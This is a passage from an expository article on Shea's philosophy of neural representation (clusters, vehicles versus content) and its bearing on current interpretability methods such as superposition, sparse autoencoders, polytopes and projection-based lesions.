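The contents of hidden-layer clusters derive from the contents of the outputs, since a cluster can only represent a property that is relevant to what the outputs represent. In a supervised network, the modeller decides what the outputs represent. The modeller's standard of correctness also affects where the clusters are, because the researcher discards misclassified samples before looking for clusters. Shea accepts all this, but thinks it is progress to derive hidden contents that nobody chose from output contents that everyone accepts. He also suggests that in an animal, natural selection could take the modeller's place by determining what a reward or error signal is for.

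Clusters are also not concepts. When NETtalk's vowel cluster is active, it represents that the presented letter is a vowel, a complete claim that can be true or false. But no part of the vehicle stands for the letter while another part stands for being a vowel. The claim is always about the current input, so the network can't use the cluster to represent that some other letter is a vowel. The concept of a vowel, by contrast, isn't true or false by itself and can be combined with many subjects.

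Shea thinks a cluster could also serve as a concept if another system combined it with a representation of a subject and used the combination accordingly. Anyone who proposes this has to describe how the system combines them, and Shea complains that many people don't. His theory does not cover thinking that links existing concepts, such as learning that dogs bark.

### Shea's later theory of content

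Shea's paper on representational development applies these ideas to Fodor's argument that most concepts are innate. Fodor held that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis, and that nobody can test a hypothesis they can't already represent. So even the concept of a carburettor seems to be innate, unless people build it from simpler concepts, and Fodor thought few concepts are built that way.

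Shea replies that NETtalk acquired new representations without inferring them from old ones. Before training, its hidden units carried correlational information about many things but represented nothing. The training algorithm used that information to adjust the weights, and the hidden layer ended up with separate regions for vowels and consonants. This also lets him answer Fodor, who asked what distributed representations are distributed over. Shea can say that they are distributed over units that carry information but need not represent anything.

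Shea checks the result against two theories of content. On Fodor's theory, a state represents vowels if it correlates with them and its other correlations depend on that one, but not the other way round. NETtalk's vowel region also correlates with certain letter shapes, but only because it correlates with vowels, and the correlation with vowels is the one that helps the network choose phonemes. On Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains why the system came to behave as it does. On both theories, the network has representations after training and none before. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because of an objection already raised in the thesis, that in a supervised network the modeller's training makes Fodor's dependence hold.

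*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) develops another of the thesis's ideas, that facts outside a system help to determine what its vehicles are. Shea describes a device with two input screens that show coloured shapes. It cuts each shape on the first screen into as many pieces as there are shapes on the second, and vice versa. It then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each screen. Suppose the first screen has two shapes with a total area of 5, and the second has three with a total area of 7. The device produces six shapes with a total area of 12, so it has both multiplied 2 by 3 and added 5 to 7.

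Shea argues that what the device computes depends on its use. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns need, it is an adder and its vehicles are areas. If a teacher uses it to teach multiplication, its vehicles are separate shapes, and their exact sizes don't matter. Each type of vehicle must still correspond to some internal property, so the environment only selects among groupings that are already physically real. Clusters fit this pattern, since the samples only help to pick them out.

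Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, bases content on task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised. A state's content is the correlation, or the map-like correspondence, that best explains how the system came to perform the task. Success is still central, as it was in the argument from new cases, but a modeller no longer has to define it. Shea mostly sets aside functions that people assign to a system, because these presuppose that the people's intentions already have content.

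Rupert (2021), in a commentary also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, summarises one of the book's examples. In it, people learn to sort images into two kinds and develop hidden units that respond to particular images. The units fall into two groups, one for each response, and each unit represents the image it responds to. These groups are sets of units, not regions of activation space, so Shea's later theory of content does not depend on the claim that clusters are the vehicles.

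Rupert objects to the role of success. He thinks cognitive science tries to explain distinctive patterns of behaviour, whether or not they are successful. For example, someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. This is neither a success nor a failure, but its explanation may well involve representations. The objection has less force against the argument from new cases, because a supervised network has a definite standard of success. But networks also make systematic mistakes, and a theory that starts from success may explain little about a network like the one in the tank story.

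In his replies to reviewers of the book, Shea reports a more basic objection from Frances Egan, that the properties he uses to determine content can explain behaviour without any appeal to content. This is close to the sceptic's point about vowels and correlations. Shea's 2013 paper suggests a reply. It treats content as a real property that a system has because of its internal organisation and its relations to its environment, including what it has learned to do. If content consists of such facts, an explanation that cites them in the right combination already appeals to content, even if it doesn't use the word.

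## Clusters and the search for features in deep networks

Deep networks, which have many hidden layers, have revived the question of which internal states carry content. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the working parts of a trained network in order to explain how it produces its outputs. Most expect these parts to be "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) provisionally describes a feature as a correspondence between some aspect of a model's internals and an external condition that the model uses in its task.

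### From single neurons to directions

Early interpretability work on image classifiers studied single units, called neurons. Some neurons seemed to respond to one visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat ears, car wheels and clock faces. Shea had raised the same problem about the disjunctive contents of hidden units in much smaller networks.

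A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions are not all perpendicular. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, encode three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. An input with only the first feature produces the activations (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by multiplying the activations by the matching components of that feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the layer then sets negative numbers to zero, as the common ReLU activation function does, only the first feature remains.

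When the first two features are present, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still detects the right two, though at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Superposition also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first neuron responds to all three features.

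A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation pattern as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training penalises it for reproducing the pattern badly and for using many directions at once. Researchers then examine the inputs for which a given direction has the most weight, and use them to label it.

The result depends partly on the experimenter's settings, which can produce a few coarse features or many fine ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between these, a problem known as feature splitting. They think the problem looks worse than it is because researchers assume that each network has a single correct decomposition. They find this assumption in the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,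 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Biologists, by contrast, explain the same organism at several levels. Shea's thesis similarly allows a cluster for dogs to sit inside a larger cluster for mammals, with both carrying content.

At least one leading team has since become less ambitious. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described his team's shift to a more pragmatic approach, in which they judge their work by testable tasks related to safety problems in current models.

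Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Activation Oracles*, which Anthropic lists among its December 2025 papers, trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. This reverses Shea's order of work, because an answer proposes a content without identifying its vehicle.

### Separating vehicle from content

In both Shea's account and the search for directions, a vehicle is spread over many units, and the aim is a description that is more abstract than a list of weights but still describes the mechanism. Williams and colleagues list Shea's 2007 paper among the philosophical works that "in many ways" prefigured the debate over whether networks represent features as directions. They do not claim that it influenced interpretability researchers, and the resemblance may come from Shea and these researchers working on the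 same problem.

They also want researchers to say what a vehicle is before saying what it means. In interpretability research, "feature" sometimes means an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. Confusing them makes it harder to separate the question of whether a language model represents facts about real things or only the statistics of words from the question of whether its vehicles correspond to single neurons. Someone who reports a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may have answered the second question for one direction but only assumed an answer to the first.

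Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similarly want researchers who compare whole networks to identify the vehicles and explain how these contribute to success and failure. They draw on Shea's 2018 book, and suggest that mechanistic interpretability could help to find the vehicles. They criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to arrange their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. They object that similar arrangements do not determine what any internal state represents, or when it is in error. They also cite work by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

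### Counting clusters and directions

Shea holds that clusters carry content, while most interpretability researchers hold that directions do. Suppose a hidden layer encodes ten independent yes-or-no features of animals, such as being hairy or being a pet. Each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and the layer's activation for an animal is the sum of the directions for the features it has. The features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the layer can have 1,024 clusters, but it needs only ten directions.

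The difference matters for generalisation. If the training set has 500 animals, more than half of the possible clusters are empty. An animal with a new combination of features would not join any existing cluster, so Shea's explanation of success on new cases would not apply to it. But a later layer that responds to each direction separately could still classify the animal correctly. The content rule also has a problem, because hairy animals belong to 512 of the possible clusters, so being hairy is not distinctive of any one of them. Only a whole combination of ten features is distinctive of a single cluster.

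In the thesis, Shea answers this by suggesting that some clusters may be sums of others, in which case the primitive vehicles are the "basic clusters" that generate the rest. Ten basic clusters would be enough for the animals. To find them, he proposes principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

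He also sees a risk in this, because several sets of axes can describe the same points equally well. Suppose there are only two features and four equally common clusters, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The variance is 1/4 in every direction, so principal components analysis gives no basis for choosing the two feature directions over the diagonals. Shea's safeguard is that most components should point to regions that a cluster occupies. Measured from (0, 0), both feature directions lead to clusters, while the diagonal direction (1, −1) leads to empty space, so applying the safeguard gives the right axes. But the analysis normally measures from the average point, (0.5, 0.5), and from there only the diagonals lead to clusters. The safeguard therefore works only if the researcher already knows which point stands for the absence of both features.

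Superposition is a bigger obstacle. Principal components are at right angles, and there can't be more of them than there are units, so the method can't find three overlapping directions in a layer of two neurons. Sparse autoencoders remove both restrictions. In language, a feature may also never occur alone, because every word has many properties at once. If so, there is no basic cluster for the safeguard to find. Shea allows that a component may occasionally be unoccupied by accident, but in a language model this could be normal.

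Appealing to basic clusters solves the counting problem, but by giving up much of what distinguished clusters from directions. Shea describes the components as semantic dimensions. That description fits the modest version of his proposal, in which patterns combine the centres of clusters, much better than the radical version, in which a whole cluster is one vehicle.

A recent type of network has something like the modest version built into its design. Mørup (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, forces each layer to pass on a mixture of learned patterns called archetypes, with weights that are never negative and always add up to one. In one illustration, each layer has ten archetypes, and Mørup shows what each stands for with its two nearest training images. Unlike cluster centres, archetypes are the corners of the region that activations can occupy, and activations may not cluster around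 them. Archetypes also share a fixed total weight, so an input that matches two of them equally well gets at most half of each. Mørup imposes this structure, whereas Shea expected to find his in networks that nobody had designed to have it.

### Polytopes

Another candidate for the vehicle is a region with sharp boundaries. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, so each unit in the next layer divides activation space in two along a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the same units are active, so the next layer performs a single linear calculation.

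The "polytope lens", proposed in a 2022 paper, treats groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units of meaning. Like Shea's processing topography analysis, it draws boundaries according to how later layers respond. The paper also provides some of the best evidence that something like Shea's clusters exists in deep networks. When activations from an image classifier and a small language model were grouped by distance, most of the groups had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. But the paper also reports directions that mostly had a single meaning, so its results don't settle whether polytope groups or directions are the better unit. It acknowledges that clustering doesn't separate a region's meaning into component features, which is also the difficulty with the 1,024 clusters.

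Even a network with random weights has polytopes, so Shea's objection about untrained networks applies to anyone who assigns a content to every polytope. The number of polytopes can also grow exponentially with the number of units, and *On polytopes* argues that listing them all, or understanding them "holistically", is intractable.

In 2016 the philosopher Feraz Azhar had proposed a different kind of polytope, a region of the hidden layer's space whose points all produce the same output. This avoids the weakness in Shea's argument from closeness, since two nearby points that lead to different outputs fall in different regions. But if the final output alone sets the boundaries, intermediate categories are lost. NETtalk's vowel cluster, for example, would be split up because its letters lead to many different phonemes.

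### The notional lesion

Shea's thesis also proposes an experiment that could show whether a component does the work he assigns to it. Where modellers had deleted single hidden units, Shea suggests deleting a cluster or a principal component, which he calls a notional lesion. If u is a vector of length one that points along the component, the researcher replaces every activation pattern h with

h' = h − (h·u)u.

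The product h·u measures how far the pattern extends along u, and the formula subtracts that much. Shea predicts that the network will do no better than chance on samples from the deleted cluster and that its other answers will hardly change. If the researcher deletes component a, the network should treat a sample from the cluster a + b + c as it previously treated samples from b + c. For example, if it had classed an animal as docile, hairy and a pet, it would now class the animal only as hairy and a pet.

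The last prediction follows if a is at right angles to b and c, because the subtraction then leaves b and c unchanged. It can fail under superposition. In the two-neuron example, an input with only the second and third features produces the point (−1, 0). Deleting the first feature's direction, (1, 0), moves this point to (0, 0), which is also the point for an input with no features. The deletion has therefore erased the second and third features, even though the input lacked the first.

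The test can also go wrong with simple clusters. In the four-sample network described earlier, the clusters were centred on (0.875, 0.85) and (0.125, 0.15), which lie in almost the same direction from zero. If a researcher deletes the direction of the second centre, the first centre moves to about (0.10, −0.08) and the second to (0, 0). A later layer with its boundary halfway between the original clusters would now give both groups the second cluster's answer. It would still classify the second cluster's samples correctly but would misclassify the first's, the reverse of Shea's prediction. The two clusters lie at the high and low ends of a single direction, so deleting that direction does not delete just one of them.

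Interpretability researchers have used the same subtraction in Iterative Null Space Projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. A researcher trains a linear classifier to detect a property from a network's activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this until such classifiers fail. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that the method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. If a direction in NETtalk tracked both vowel sounds and the letters that usually stand for them, removing it would remove both. Shea's lesion has the same limitation. It can show that later layers use a component, but choosing between contents requires something else, such as the content rule or carefully chosen samples.

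In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead injected states with known contents into language models' activations and tested whether the models could report them. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald later showed that the results establish only that a model can notice that something has changed, not that it has direct access to the content of the injected state. Lindsey's experiment measures what a model reports about itself, whereas Shea's test concerns how a network treats ordinary samples. A closer counterpart to Shea's test would add component a to a sample from b + c and check whether the network then treats it like a sample from a + b + c.

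### Whether a population has distinct vehicles

All these proposals assume that researchers can tell one vehicle from another. Shea's 2018 book requires them to do so by finding different contents in different parts of a system at different stages of processing. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston doubts that this is always possible.

Burnston's main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the main direction of movement or to the main colour. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice. Mante and colleagues therefore analysed the whole population and used its first twelve principal components to find a direction for each of these four variables. Colour still affected the population when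 the monkey had to judge movement, but it didn't push the activity along the choice direction.

Shea interprets this as one vehicle for the cue and a two-dimensional vehicle for movement and colour, which the system transforms into a signal for the choice. Burnston asks why movement and colour should not each have their own vehicle, or share a single three-dimensional vehicle with the cue. The recordings do not favour any of these divisions, because every cell contributes to all the directions and all the variables are present throughout. Shea replies that merging the cue with the inputs would explain less, but Burnston thinks this shows only that one description is more useful.

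Burnston himself offers the best reply to the doubt that there are vehicles. He proposes that contents have distinct vehicles if variations in them have distinct effects on the system's activity and these effects help it to perform its task. Distinct vehicles can then share every cell. Mante and colleagues found such effects in a recurrent network that they trained on the same task. When the task was to judge movement, a brief pulse of movement pushed the network towards a choice and the effect lasted, while the effect of a colour pulse faded. When the task was to judge colour, the pattern was reversed. This is evidence about the model, though, and the recordings from monkeys do not show the effects of such interventions.

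The spatial part of Burnston's objection has little force against treating clusters or directions as vehicles, since neither requires separate cells. The temporal part is harder to answer for a recurrent network, which has no sequence of layers to separate one stage from the next. Shea already identifies the vehicles in such networks with processes that unfold over time, such as the tendency to settle into a stable state, rather than with clusters of momentary patterns. This position is close to Burnston's own.

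### Computation in deep networks

Vehicles also matter for what kind of computation a deep network performs. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) still takes representations to be distributed patterns in each layer's activation space, citing his 2007 paper. He now asks why it makes sense for a network to go from one representation to the next.

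Shea calls a step content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of the particular contents involved. Going directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is an example, since it depends on facts about dogs. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is not content-specific, because it would work equally well for robins.

Shea thinks that most steps between the layers of a basic deep network are content-specific. Learning which images show trains gives a network almost no help in learning which show cherries. He cites Güçlü and van Gerven's analysis of an image classifier, in which successive layers seemed to turn edges and blobs into shapes and textures, and then into parts of objects. If each arrangement of edges leads to its own shape, the network has learned many separate transitions and no general rule. It can then answer quickly, but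 it needs a lot of training, and learning something new can destroy what it learned before.

Some systems, such as the differentiable neural computer that Graves and colleagues built in 2016, add a different kind of step. This system stores explicit records of earlier situations and compares the present one with them, calculating similarity in the same way whatever the records contain. Shea argues that human concepts combine the two kinds of computation, because the same concept of a dog can be used both to recognise a dog and to make a logical inference.

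The distinction depends on which vehicles one chooses. At the level of single units, every network applies the same multiplication and addition to all its inputs, so Shea restricts his claim to distributed patterns. Even there, he finds possible exceptions in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some of their components seem to attend to whichever word is the object of a sentence, or to track which expressions refer to the same thing. A list of transitions between clusters would need a separate entry for every noun the component can handle, whereas a description in terms of directions might need only one if the network encodes a noun's role as object separately from its identity.
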